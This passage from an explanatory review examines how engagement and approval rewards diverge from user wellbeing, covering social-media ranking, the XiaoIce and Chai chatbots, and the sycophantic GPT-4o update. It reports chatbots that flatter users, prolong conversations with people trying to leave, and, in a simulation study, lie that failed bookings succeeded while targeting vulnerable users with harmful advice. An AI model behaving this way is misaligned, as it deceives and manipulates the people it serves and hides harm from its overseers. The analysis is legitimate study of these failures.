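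According to the Journal, Facebook's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were shifting towards outrage and sensationalism because such posts did well. They also found that misinformation and violent content were especially common among reshared posts. The Washington Post's *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'* (2021) reports that Facebook later reduced the weight of the angry face in stages, to zero in September 2020. The company's data scientists found that people then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were just as active as before. This suggests that Facebook could remove part of the problem with little loss of engagement.

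Facebook replied that political divisions had been growing for decades before it existed and that a ranking change was not their source. This fairly answers the charge that Facebook created the divisions, but it does not address the narrower point made by the company's researchers, that the ranking rewarded divisive posts. Neither the reply nor the disclosed findings show whether the change affected people's wellbeing, which was Zuckerberg's stated reason for making it.

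*Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* found that hostile posts about political opponents draw more engagement on two of the largest platforms. The finding is correlational, and the paper could not determine how much ranking contributed because the companies don't disclose enough to outside researchers about how their systems work.

### The tweets people wanted and the tweets they got

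An audit of Twitter (now X) compared the tweets Twitter's ranking chose with the tweets users said they wanted. In April 2023, the ranking used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Twitter's randomised experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with a chronological feed.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) report their audit of Twitter's ranking in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person and covered the page so they couldn't see the tweets yet. The team also collected the ten most recent tweets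 from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order, including how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The table gives the average difference between the engagement ranking and the chronological feed, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
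| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's or author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the opposing political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (political only) | −0.18 |

Participants wanted the tweets chosen by the ranking only very slightly more than the most recent tweets, and they wanted its political tweets less than the most recent political ones. The ranking's tweets did make people a little happier. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranking to make readers happier and less angry, because they assumed that people return to a site that makes them feel good.

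The team then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by whether the person had said yes, no or indifferent to seeing more like them. The top ten contained less anger and hostility than the tweets selected by engagement, but mostly because people had rejected tweets from their political opponents and attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. When the team broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell substantially and people did not get more tweets from their own side. Twitter would have far more than 20 tweets to choose from, so these results give only a rough idea of what such a ranking would do in practice.

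The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, and each ranking was recorded at a single moment. Participants also rated every tweet, though they would normally scroll past many. These limits make the exact figures uncertain, but they don't easily explain why the same people rated one list of political tweets below the other.

*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* examined tweets from the same period and found that the ranking cut the visibility of tweets with no likes by about 88%. This fits a system that favours engagement, but the researchers counted the likes weeks after publication, so some of those tweets may have had none because the ranking had hidden them.

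### An impulsive self and a reflective self

A platform designed only to make its users happy could still wrongly take consumption as a sign that they want more. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

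Their mathematical model divides each user into an impulsive self, which reacts to the item on the screen, and a reflective self, which cares whether the visit is worthwhile. The reflective self decides whether to open the app. After each item, the impulsive self may carry straight on to the next. The reflective self can end the session only when the impulsive self isn't interested.

Four quantities determine what happens:

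- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the person could have done with that time.
- q is the probability that the reflective self is still interested after each item.
- p is the probability that an item makes the impulsive self continue, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its "moreishness".

The expected session length (in items) and the expected net benefit are then:

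Length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the items the reflective self wants. The second covers the items the person views after the reflective self wants to stop, each of which reduces the benefit by W. If the expected benefit is negative, the person doesn't open the app.

Suppose v is 1.6, W is 1 and q is 0.8. The reflective self wants five items on average and gains 0.6 from each, so without an impulsive self the benefit is 3. The platform can now change its content in several ways:

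| Content | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Interesting for longer (q = 0.833) | 0 | 6 | 3.6 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 6 | 2 |
| Much more moreish | 0.75 | 8 | 0 |
| Slightly more moreish still | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

In the second and third rows, the platform records the same increase from five items to six, but the user is better off in one case and worse off in the other. The platform cannot distinguish these cases by session length alone. In the last row the user quits altogether, which would be hard to explain from the platform's data because engagement had risen with every earlier change.

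Moreish content can be good for users in this model, because it may also be worth more to them. Suppose that v = 1.6 + p. As p increases from 0 to 0.55, the benefit rises from 3 to about 4.5 and the session grows from 5 items to about 6.2. Up to this point, increasing engagement helps the user. But the session is longest when p is about 0.88, where the user views about 12.4 items and gets no net benefit.

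The model shows how engagement and benefit can diverge, but not how often they do. It also treats the reflective self's view as the person's real interest, which is a value judgement. And it assumes that users know how much a visit is worth to them on average, so they don't keep opening an app that leaves them worse off. People who underestimate how long they will scroll may keep opening such an app.

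Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks whether users could retrain the system themselves. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but gets drawn into a favourite singer's distracting songs. Suppose the singer holds their attention for ten songs at a time and calm music for four. To make calm music the better choice for a system that maximises engagement, the person has to accept the singer less than 40% of the time, since 0.4 × 10 = 4. That means turning down songs they would enjoy now to get better recommendations later, which is only worthwhile for people who plan far enough ahead.

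Shirali finds that even a small signal that takes slight effort, such as an extra click, makes this much easier. YouTube's "Not interested" button could serve this purpose. But *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) surveyed 300 American adults and found that 44% didn't know the button existed. Those who knew about it rated its effectiveness 3.42 out of 5.

### The sleep reminder that increased late-night use

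Luo and colleagues (2026) studied a Chinese short-video platform whose attempt to reduce unhealthy use led to more of it. The platform had over 400 million daily users, who spent an average of about 1.8 hours a day on it. For a week in spring 2022, it promoted videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. The campaign was partly a public gesture of social responsibility and partly an experiment.

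The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the campaign. When these users opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the system added a small bonus to the scores of the reminder videos until they had received one. Everyone else had the ordinary ranking. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from each group. About 18.5% of the campaign group received a reminder, versus 2.3% of the others.

| Period | Late-night use | Total use |
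|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +14.75% | +2.18% |
| Eight weeks later | +3.6% | No significant difference |

Both figures for the campaign week compare everyone in the two groups, including the many people who never received a reminder. In between, total use stayed about 0.8% to 1% higher for six weeks. Because the platform assigned people at random and the groups were very similar beforehand, the results are strong evidence that the campaign increased late-night use. People who never opened the app at night were unaffected, as expected.

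Luo and colleagues attribute the result to what they call forced exploration. Suppose a user likes celebrity videos but the system underestimates this. It rarely shows them any, so it gets little evidence that would correct its estimate. The reminder shows the user a celebrity. If the user watches, the system updates its estimate and recommends more similar entertainment, even after the bonus has ended.

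A system that learns from viewing time cannot detect that a video was meant to make people stop watching. When a singer delivers that message in a 20-second reminder, a viewer who finishes it because they like the singer produces much the same data as one who finishes it, agrees and puts down the phone. The system can then treat both viewings as signs of interest in celebrities.

The recommendations changed as this explanation predicts. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign, such as games, anime and sports, gained a larger share of people's feeds, and the change persisted after the campaign ended. Time spent on live broadcasts, which the video ranking doesn't control, stayed the same. That counts against the idea that the reminders simply made people fonder of the platform.

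Other evidence for the mechanism is weaker. Luo and colleagues expected the largest changes among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the system had the most to learn about them. The estimates follow this pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant. Games gained more than celebrity videos did, which doesn't quite fit an explanation based on celebrities. People also became more likely to watch recommended videos in almost every category. The researchers attribute this to better matching within categories, but acknowledge they can't rule out an advertising effect.

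The effect is also surprisingly large. If the campaign worked only through the reminders, people who received one because of it used the app almost 93% more at night that week. One short video, among the roughly 400 that the platform shows a typical user each day, would have had to cause the whole increase. The increase is therefore better established than the reason for it.

The study didn't measure sleep, mood or satisfaction. The campaign clearly failed to meet its own goal of reducing late-night use, and people who watch videos at 3 a.m. are presumably losing some sleep. But the improved matching could also mean they enjoyed the videos more, so the net effect on their wellbeing is unknown.

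### What engagement gets right

Engagement is some evidence of what people want. People usually skip videos that bore them, and a recommender that ignored this would be worse for nearly everyone. In the Twitter audit, people slightly preferred the engagement ranking's tweets overall. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised rankings left consumers substantially better off than a standard list of bestsellers, although some gained much more than others.

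What people say they want isn't a perfect guide either, because they may give answers that sound respectable. Economists have traditionally trusted choices more than statements for this reason. People also deliberately choose some of the content that critics blame on recommenders. Milli and colleagues describe YouTube research that found people often reach politically extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites rather than through recommendations.

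Even deliberate engagement can mislead a recommender. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 of whom said they had engaged with content, or avoided doing so, to influence what other people saw. A like from one of these users may be meant to help the person who made the video.

Whether people keep coming back over months is probably a better guide to how much they benefit than how long they stay each time. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the impulsive self can prolong a visit, but the reflective self decides whether to make another one. Milli and colleagues offer some support from industry. They report that experts from seven major platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve retention, the share of users who keep using a service.

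Many platforms now use survey answers, but Milli and colleagues say that engagement still dominates their rankings. Survey answers are much rarer than clicks and harder to predict, and advertising gives companies a reason to keep people there longer. Lerman describes recommenders in 2026 similarly.

### The dispute about wellbeing

Lerman notes that meta-analyses consistently associate heavier use of digital platforms with poorer mental health, but that researchers still dispute whether platform use is the cause. Poor mental health may lead people to spend more time online, or a third factor such as loneliness may contribute to both. *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging* reports links between Twitter use and several outcomes, which need not all be harmful, since a sense of belonging is usually good.

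Experiments in which people give up social media can test whether using it affects their wellbeing. Kleinberg and colleagues summarise them as showing that people who stop don't seem less happy, and that some seem happier. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that every extra hour of use reflects an hour's worth of benefit. But people who leave a platform lose their friends' messages, the news and the advertisements as well as the ranking, so these experiments can't show how much of the effect comes from rewarding engagement.

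Changing only the ranking would be a better test. Experiments by Guess and colleagues on Facebook and Instagram, described by Milli and colleagues, found no significant effect of the ranking on political polarisation over up to three months. Polarisation isn't wellbeing, but the result is a reason not to assume that the momentary anger in the Twitter audit adds up to a lasting change. However, the experiments changed individual users' feeds while everyone else kept posting for the old ranking, so they would not have detected any effect on what people choose to post.

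An average effect near zero could also hide serious harm to a minority. Lerman cites evidence that short-video recommenders show more extreme dieting content to people at risk of eating disorders. A longer viewing session may be a sign of illness in such a person, but a system rewarded for watch time would count it as a success.

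## Chatbots trained on conversation length and user approval

Two companion chatbots were built around measures closer to VITA's reward for speech duration than those of any recommender system. Microsoft judged its chatbot XiaoIce by the number of turns in a conversation, and Chai Research trained a program to pick the replies that kept people writing. ChatGPT has learned partly from users' approval, a reward that fails in a different way.

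### XiaoIce and turns per session

Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China in May 2014 as a companion that people could form long-term emotional connections with. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) defines the chatbot's measure of success as the expected number of conversation turns per session (CPS). A turn is a message from the user and the chatbot's reply.

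| Version launched | Average CPS | Active users |
|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | 5 | 2.9 million |
| July 2014 | 7 | 5 million |
| August 2015 | 19 | 20 million |
| August 2016 | 23 | 150 million |
| August 2017 | 23 | 500 million |
| July 2018 | 23 | 660 million |

Conversations between people averaged 9 turns in Microsoft's own user study, so Zhou and colleagues conclude that XiaoIce did substantially better than human conversation. VITA similarly outscored the human coach on its reward. It is more likely that both measures count something other than good conversation.

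XiaoIce was described as a reinforcement learning system with CPS as its reward, but engineers wrote many of its rules by hand. They used A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users, to see whether a change raised CPS or the number of active users. People therefore did much of the optimising that VITA left to an algorithm, but CPS still influenced what they built. One component changed the subject when the user seemed bored, for instance after a reply like "OK" or "I see". In a month-long test, it added half a turn to the average conversation. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a user who says he is bored and going to bed. XiaoIce brings up a song, and the conversation continues.

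The team took precautions against misleading gains in CPS. A chatbot can prolong a conversation by repeatedly asking what the user means, but few people will come back to it, so the team averaged CPS over one to six months. It also gave XiaoIce skills such as reporting the weather and controlling household devices. These shorten conversations by finishing tasks quickly, but the team expected them to strengthen people's attachment to XiaoIce in the long run.

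The average number of conversation turns per session (CPS) can rise because people leave. Suppose one person has a 40-turn session with a chatbot each day and another has a 6-turn session, for an average of 23. If the second person stops using the chatbot, the average rises to 40. Microsoft also counted active users, and that number would fall. The two measures diverged after Microsoft added a component for recognising users' emotions. The component made no significant difference to CPS, but active users on the social network Weibo rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months.

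Neither measure shows whether XiaoIce improved anyone's wellbeing. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) treats the high CPS and the longest sessions as proof of the chatbot's value in people's daily lives. The longest session lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes and had 7,151 turns, an average of one every 15 seconds. Zhou and colleagues list the same session, but they also warn that people might become addicted and say they introduced a 30-minute timeout for the sake of users' health. The timeout was a sensible limit, and the team needed it because CPS counts every turn as a success, no matter how long the session has lasted.

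### Chai's reward for another message

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) explain in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* how the company tried to lengthen conversations and improve retention, meaning the share of new users active on a given later day.

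The company first labelled the chatbot's past replies automatically. In the version that worked best, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least two more messages after it, so only the first eight replies in a ten-turn conversation would count. A small language model, called a reward model, then learned to predict these labels for new replies. For each user message, the chatbot drafted four replies and the app sent the one with the highest predicted score. The chatbot itself did not change, so all the gains came from choosing among replies it might have given anyway.

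The label counts against the last replies in a conversation, whatever the reason it ended. People who stop for unrelated reasons, such as dinner being ready, add only noise, which averages out over millions of conversations. But if people tend to leave after a reply that settles their worry, the reward model will learn to give such replies low scores.

Irvine and colleagues compared three versions of the reward model over thirty days, each with its own group of new users. One predicted whether the conversation would continue, another predicted whether the user would accept the reply without pressing a button to get a different one, and the third predicted both. The table shows changes relative to using no reward model.

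| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30% increase makes it 13%.

The version with the largest increase in conversation length had the smallest improvement in retention. The margins on the retention figures are about 4.5 points each. If those are standard errors, the gap between the first two versions is about twice its standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The results do undermine the summary at the start of the report, which says that conversations up to 70% longer translated into a 30% rise in retention, because the version with that rise in the thirty-day test had conversations only 17% longer. The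 report also looks unfinished, with "X%" printed where some of the results should be.

Users who have longer conversations with other chatbots don't necessarily return more often either. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) examined records from Zo, another Microsoft chatbot, and found that users with the longest sessions had fewer of them, and that the most frequent users had shorter sessions. This finding is correlational, so it can't show that long conversations discourage people from returning. Among students in the week-long coaching study by Shah and colleagues, the number of messages a student sent correlated only moderately with their length (r = 0.34).

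Irvine and colleagues assume that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk for longer and come back, but they did not measure mood, loneliness or wellbeing. As with recommenders, retention may be a better proxy than conversation length, but a lonely person may come back to a companion chatbot because they have grown dependent on it, and a system trained on retention would be rewarded for that too.

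### When the user says goodbye

A reward for further messages works especially badly when someone is trying to leave. Under Chai's label, wishing a tired user good night would count as unengaging if they then went to bed, while a reply that drew two more messages would count as engaging even if the user wrote them out of guilt or annoyance.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues found replies of this kind on companion apps, in the form of manipulative farewells. Chai's label would favour them, but Irvine and colleagues did not examine farewells, so their results don't show whether the training encouraged such replies.

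Zhou and colleagues give a less clear-cut example from XiaoIce. A woman waiting for a late train says she is exhausted and wishes XiaoIce good night, and it replies that it isn't sleepy yet. She says goodbye in her fourth message and "Seriously, good night" in her seventh. XiaoIce then asks whether she ever feels lonely, and they talk about love until she leaves after more than 30 turns. Zhou and colleagues present this as XiaoIce comforting someone after a break-up. They may be right, since she says she is glad of the company and XiaoIce suggests bedtime early on. The conversation would count as a success under CPS even if she regretted it the next morning.

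### The GPT-4o update that flattered people

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which AI researchers call sycophancy. On 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version.

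OpenAI first trains its models on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

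OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. That can happen even when the primary signal doesn't change. Suppose, hypothetically, that a user announces an impulsive plan to quit their job. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.3 on expected approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has 20% of the weight, the candid reply scores higher overall, 0.70 to 0.58. At 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.66 to 0.60. The two tie when approval has one third of the weight, and designers who test only small increases may not notice how close they are to that point.

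OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. Approval likely contributed, but OpenAI's account doesn't show how much, because the company did not publish the weights or a comparison without the thumbs data.

The tests missed the problem for two main reasons. First, none of OpenAI's pre-release tests checked for sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related issues. Second, the company judged the update in an A/B test partly by thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, so the good result was weak evidence that the model was better for people. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI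 released it anyway because the users who tried it liked it, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. That should help with flattery that users tire of after a week, but it would do less for someone who remains satisfied with a chatbot for months while seeing less of their friends.

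The flattering behaviour is well documented, since OpenAI confirmed it, but neither account includes any measurement of its effect on users' wellbeing.

### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the effect of training on user approval more directly than is possible from OpenAI's accounts. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, to produce replies that users approved of. Other language models played the users. The conversations involved emotional support, travel bookings, advice about risky choices, and politics.

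Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the booking conversations, the tool failed without the user's knowledge. Users reacted badly when told about the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In other conversations, it learned to encourage harmful choices and to agree with extreme political views.

At first every simulated user rewarded such behaviour, which is unrealistic, so the team ran a version of the emotional support conversations in which only 2% of users did. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from the information it had about them and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This policy scores highest because treating all users the same way, whether well or badly, would lose the approval of one group.

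Harm to a small minority is hard to find by checking average behaviour. If 2% of users are susceptible, someone who reads conversations with 50 randomly chosen users has a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the harm either, as the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original.

The remedies Williams and colleagues tried only partly worked. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data, even when they made up three quarters of it, improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data reduced some of the bad behaviour, but in the booking conversations the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead began talking people out of making them.

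No real people took part, and the researchers chose situations in which approval and benefit would conflict. Their experiments are good evidence that a reward for approval can produce targeted harm, including in larger models from another developer. The experiments do not show how often this happens in chatbots that people use, or how many real users would approve of harmful advice.

### A trial of ChatGPT and loneliness

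In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive "engaging" voice, and also to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. A personal topic might be what the person was most grateful for, similar to one of VITA's exercises.

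The first two results columns compare randomly assigned groups, adjusting for how long people used the chatbot. The last column shows correlation with how long people chose to use it.

| Outcome at week 4 | Engaging voice, compared with text | Personal topics, compared with free choice | People with more daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1 to 4) | −0.03 | +0.03 | Higher |
| Socialising with people (0 to 5) | +0.03 (not significant) | None reported | Lower |
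| Emotional dependence on the chatbot (1 to 5) | −0.11 | −0.06 | Higher |
| Problematic use (1 to 5) | −0.04 | −0.03 | Higher |

The differences between assigned groups are small and don't support the concern that a warmer voice inevitably makes people lonelier or more dependent. At typical levels of use, the neutral voice did about as well as the engaging one. With longer use, the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use than text was.

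The adjustment for time complicates even these comparisons. People talked to the engaging voice for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, about 42% longer than the 4.35 minutes others spent using text. The voice lengthened conversations, and the adjustment removes any effect it had by doing so. The adjustment also compares somewhat different people, because six minutes a day was typical of the engaging-voice group but more than most of the text group spent. An unadjusted comparison of the groups would show the full effect of giving people one version or the other.

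The link with heavy use is the result most relevant to rewarding conversation length, and also the hardest to interpret. Heavy users ended up lonelier and more dependent, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. The chatbot may have caused this, or people whose lives got worse during the month may have turned to it more. Fang and colleagues can't tell which, because they did not assign people to different amounts of use. Heavy use was also not one of the two main questions the team registered in advance, which *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, lists as the effects of voice and of personal topics.

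Loneliness fell slightly on average over the four weeks, but so did socialising. Every participant used a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge. Participants received $100 and used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user stayed under half an hour. People who spend hours with a companion chatbot could respond differently.

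Shorter experiments have had more favourable results. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) includes one in which people answered questions about loneliness before and after spending 15 minutes with a companion chatbot, a general assistant or a limited assistant that helped only with tasks such as arithmetic and grammar. The limited assistant provides the kind of comparison that the four-week trial lacked, but an improvement measured after 15 minutes could fade within hours.

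*Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily took personal advice from chatbots but their wellbeing didn't improve. It also cites Cheng and colleagues (2026), who found that sycophantic models made people more dependent on the system and less inclined to act for others' benefit. If that holds up, it is closer to evidence of harm from flattery than anything in OpenAI's accounts. The paper also describes press reports of users whose delusions grew over days or weeks of conversation with an agreeable chatbot. Some of these users ended up in hospital or jail. The reports show how serious individual cases can be, but they can't establish what part the training reward played.

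*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) reviews some studies in which companion chatbots improved the long-term wellbeing of people who already had a moderate social network, and others that found dependence and withdrawal.

### What developers say they optimise

Companies differ in what they have disclosed about their rewards, and the company with the least ambitious goal disclosed the most.

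| Developer | Stated aim | What it published |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, for XiaoIce (2018) | Long-term engagement, measured in turns per session | Averages from its own records |
| Chai Research (2023) | Longer conversations and better retention | Its method, models and anonymised conversations |
| OpenAI (2025) | Answers that are correct, helpful and safe, follow its rules and please users | A description of its reward signals, without their weights |

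Outside researchers can use Chai's data to check what the reward model favours, for instance by comparing its scores for different replies to a goodbye. They can't do this for ChatGPT, but they can talk to it and measure how often it flatters people. Anderson and colleagues report that Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran such tests on several models and found that the models endorsed questionable views far more often than people do. Researchers can learn from such tests how a model behaves, but not which reward signal produced that behaviour, and outsiders can't confirm that OpenAI has kept its promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

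Denton and colleagues, who work at Google, write that current training methods still rely heavily on conversational ratings and other measures of immediate satisfaction. This is their view of the field, and they do not disclose which rewards Google uses. Anderson and colleagues agree and add that one reason is that companies earn more when people keep using a chatbot, even if using it less would be better for them. They also point out that users who had complained about excessive praise complained again when ChatGPT became colder. A company that responded only to complaints could alternate between the two versions without learning which was better for people.

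## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the main systems described so far. Harm counts as observed if somebody recorded it, inferred if indirect evidence suggests it, and possible if the reward would permit it but nobody has shown that it happened.

| System | Proxy | Target | Range of actions | Strength of optimisation | Target measured? | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
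| VITA | Speech duration and facial valence | Wellbeing | Three coaching actions | Weak: about 32 decisions per person after pre-training | Yes, without a control group | Possible |
| Mall robot | Rating, proper closing or number of turns | Helpful directions | Six speaking styles | Modest: under 500 encounters per reward | No | Possible |
| Storytelling robot | Engagement and language used in retelling | Language learning | Choice of story | Modest: about 423 sentences per child | Yes, with comparison groups | Possible; the children learned more words |
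| YouTube | Watch time | Satisfied viewers | Any video on the site | Strong | Partly, through later star ratings | Inferred |
| Facebook | Points for comments and reactions | Meaningful contact and wellbeing | Any post available to the user | Strong | Not in the disclosed findings | Observed in what people saw; inferred for wellbeing |
| Twitter | Predicted engagement | Tweets people want | Any tweet available to the user | Strong | Yes, by outside researchers | Observed as momentary anger |
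| Chinese video platform | Predicted viewing and reactions | Less late-night use, during the campaign | Any video on the site | Strong | Yes | Observed as more late-night use; inferred for sleep |
| XiaoIce | Turns per session | Long-term emotional connection | Free conversation | Strong, mostly through engineers' tests | No | Possible |
| Chai | Further messages | Captivating conversation | Choice among four drafts | Moderate: trained on many users, but the chatbot itself did not change | No | Possible |
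| ChatGPT (April 2025) | Several signals, including thumbs-up ratings | Correct, helpful and safe answers | Any text | Strong | Partly, but not for flattery | Observed as flattery; inferred for wellbeing |
| Chatbots with simulated users | Approval | The user's benefit | Any text | Strong | Yes, in simulation | Observed in simulation only |

None of the systems with real users combines strong optimisation with a published test of how its reward affected users' wellbeing. The platforms and chatbots learned from far more people than the robots did, and their owners published little about wellbeing. The robot studies measured outcomes more carefully, but their policies had little data to learn from, so the lack of observed harm from robots is weak evidence that their rewards are safe.

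A larger range of actions also gives a system more ways to score well for the wrong reason. VITA could only choose when to ask a question, whereas ChatGPT could learn to flatter. Despite these differences, the same three mechanisms can make the reward diverge from the target in any of these systems.

### Selection on noise

A proxy can mislead even if its errors are pure chance. Suppose that proxy = target + error, where the target and the error are independent and follow bell curves. If a system picks a reply because of its high proxy score, the expected gain in the target is:

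Target gain = proxy gain × V(target) / (V(target) + V(error))

V stands for variance, which measures how widely a quantity varies. If the target and the error have equal variance, the target gains half as much as the proxy. A reply that scores 2 points above average then has, on average, 1 point of real benefit and 1 point of error. If the error's variance is three times the target's, only a quarter of the gain is real.

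Chai's app picked the highest-scoring of four drafts. If the proxy score were the sum of the true benefit and an independent error, each with a standard deviation of 1, the winning draft would average about 1.5 above the mean on the proxy and 0.7 above it on the benefit. With a hundred drafts, the figures would be about 3.5 and 1.8. The gap between proxy and benefit widens with more drafts, but the benefit still rises, so this kind of selection helps users less than the designers expected but doesn't harm them.

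David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart, one of four variants of Goodhart's law summarised in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020). *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) relates the problem to the optimizer's curse, the tendency to overestimate the value of whichever option looks best.

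*Embedded Agency* describes this as the easiest variant to correct, because designers can adjust each score for its expected error. The adjustment changes the robot's choice only when some scores are more reliable than others, for instance because it has tried one question 5 times and another 500 times. If all the scores are equally noisy, the adjustment shrinks them by the same proportion and the same option still scores highest.

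The rule that half the gain is real also depends on the bell curves. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on how often the proxy makes extreme errors. It distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, where pushing the proxy too far does nothing for the goal, from a strong one, where it damages the goal. Suppose the microphone occasionally picks up a television, which adds ten minutes to the coachee's recorded speech. Nearly all the longest "replies" will then come from the television, and the questions before them will be no better than average. If the longest replies come from quarrels instead, choosing the questions that led to them will do harm.

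### Neglected ingredients

A proxy's errors can be systematic, as when it measures one thing that people need and leaves out another that competes with it for time. Suppose a coachee divides ten minutes between talking and quiet reflection. With x minutes of talk and 10 − x of reflection, the benefit is √(x(10 − x)).

| Minutes of talk | Minutes of reflection | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3 |
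| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

If a robot gets a quiet coachee to talk for five minutes instead of one, the benefit rises from 3 to 5. Researchers who tested the robot at this stage would correctly report that it helped. But the reward keeps rising as the coachee talks more, and at nine minutes the benefit has fallen back to 3. A robot that maximised talk would produce no benefit because it would leave no time for reflection.

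Early success is misleading because the values of talk and reflection change as talk increases. At one minute of talk, more talk adds benefit at a rate of 1.5 per minute, while the loss of reflection reduces it by only about 0.17 per minute. The two rates are equal at five minutes. At nine, more talk adds only about 0.17 per minute, while the loss of reflection reduces the benefit by 1.5 per minute.

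Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove more general results about rewards that leave out something a person values. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, and limited resources prevent all of them from increasing together. The reward covers only some of these attributes and increases whenever one of those does. If the system settles in a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, as reflection does in the example.

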